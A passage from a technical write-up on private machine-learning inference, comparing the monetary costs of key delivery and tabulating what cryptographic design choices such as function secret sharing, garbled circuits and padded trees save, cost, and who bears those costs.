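A shared benchmark would also have to include money, because the cheapest system to run isn't necessarily the one with the shortest delay. If a cloud company charged five cents for each gigabyte leaving its network, the online traffic of one BERT-base query with *FuseFSS* would cost about four cents. If an outside dealer had to deliver the 13.7 gigabytes of keys from another cloud, that would add almost 70 cents, about 15 times the cost of the online traffic. The published online times don't include this delivery.

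### What each choice saves, and who pays

Most of the improvements in these systems move a cost to another party or another time. The look-ahead adder is the main exception.

| Design choice | What it saves | What it costs | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-ahead adder instead of a ripple-carry adder | 118 of 125 rounds, or almost nine seconds between London and Virginia | No extra multiplications | Nobody, apart from the programmer |
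| Shared index instead of a binary matrix | 112 MB of the provider's upload at depth 17 | 1.6 s more per query, and more traffic between servers | The servers and the waiting client |
| Path products instead of path costs | A client download of 4.2 MB per query at depth 17 | Extra multiplications and rounds, part of the 1.8 s for finding the leaf | The servers and the waiting client |
| Padding to a full tree | Hides the shape of the tree | 131,071 comparisons at depth 17, however few nodes are real | The servers and the waiting client |
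| Homomorphic secret sharing, as in PVODTE | All messages between the servers | More than five hours of calculation on each server and an 8 GB upload at depth 17 | The servers and the client |
| Garbled circuits | All but two rounds per comparison | About 16 kilobytes of traffic per comparison | The servers, in bandwidth |
| Function secret sharing | All but one round per comparison | More than a kilobyte of single-use key per comparison on each server | The dealer and the servers, in delivery and storage |
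| More preparation, as in Antelope | Almost all online traffic | More traffic in total than Cheetah | The operators, before queries arrive |
| Larger batches | Rounds and calculation time per prediction | More memory, and a longer wait for any single answer | The servers and clients with a single query |
| Public weights | Messages for every linear layer | The secrecy of the model | The provider |
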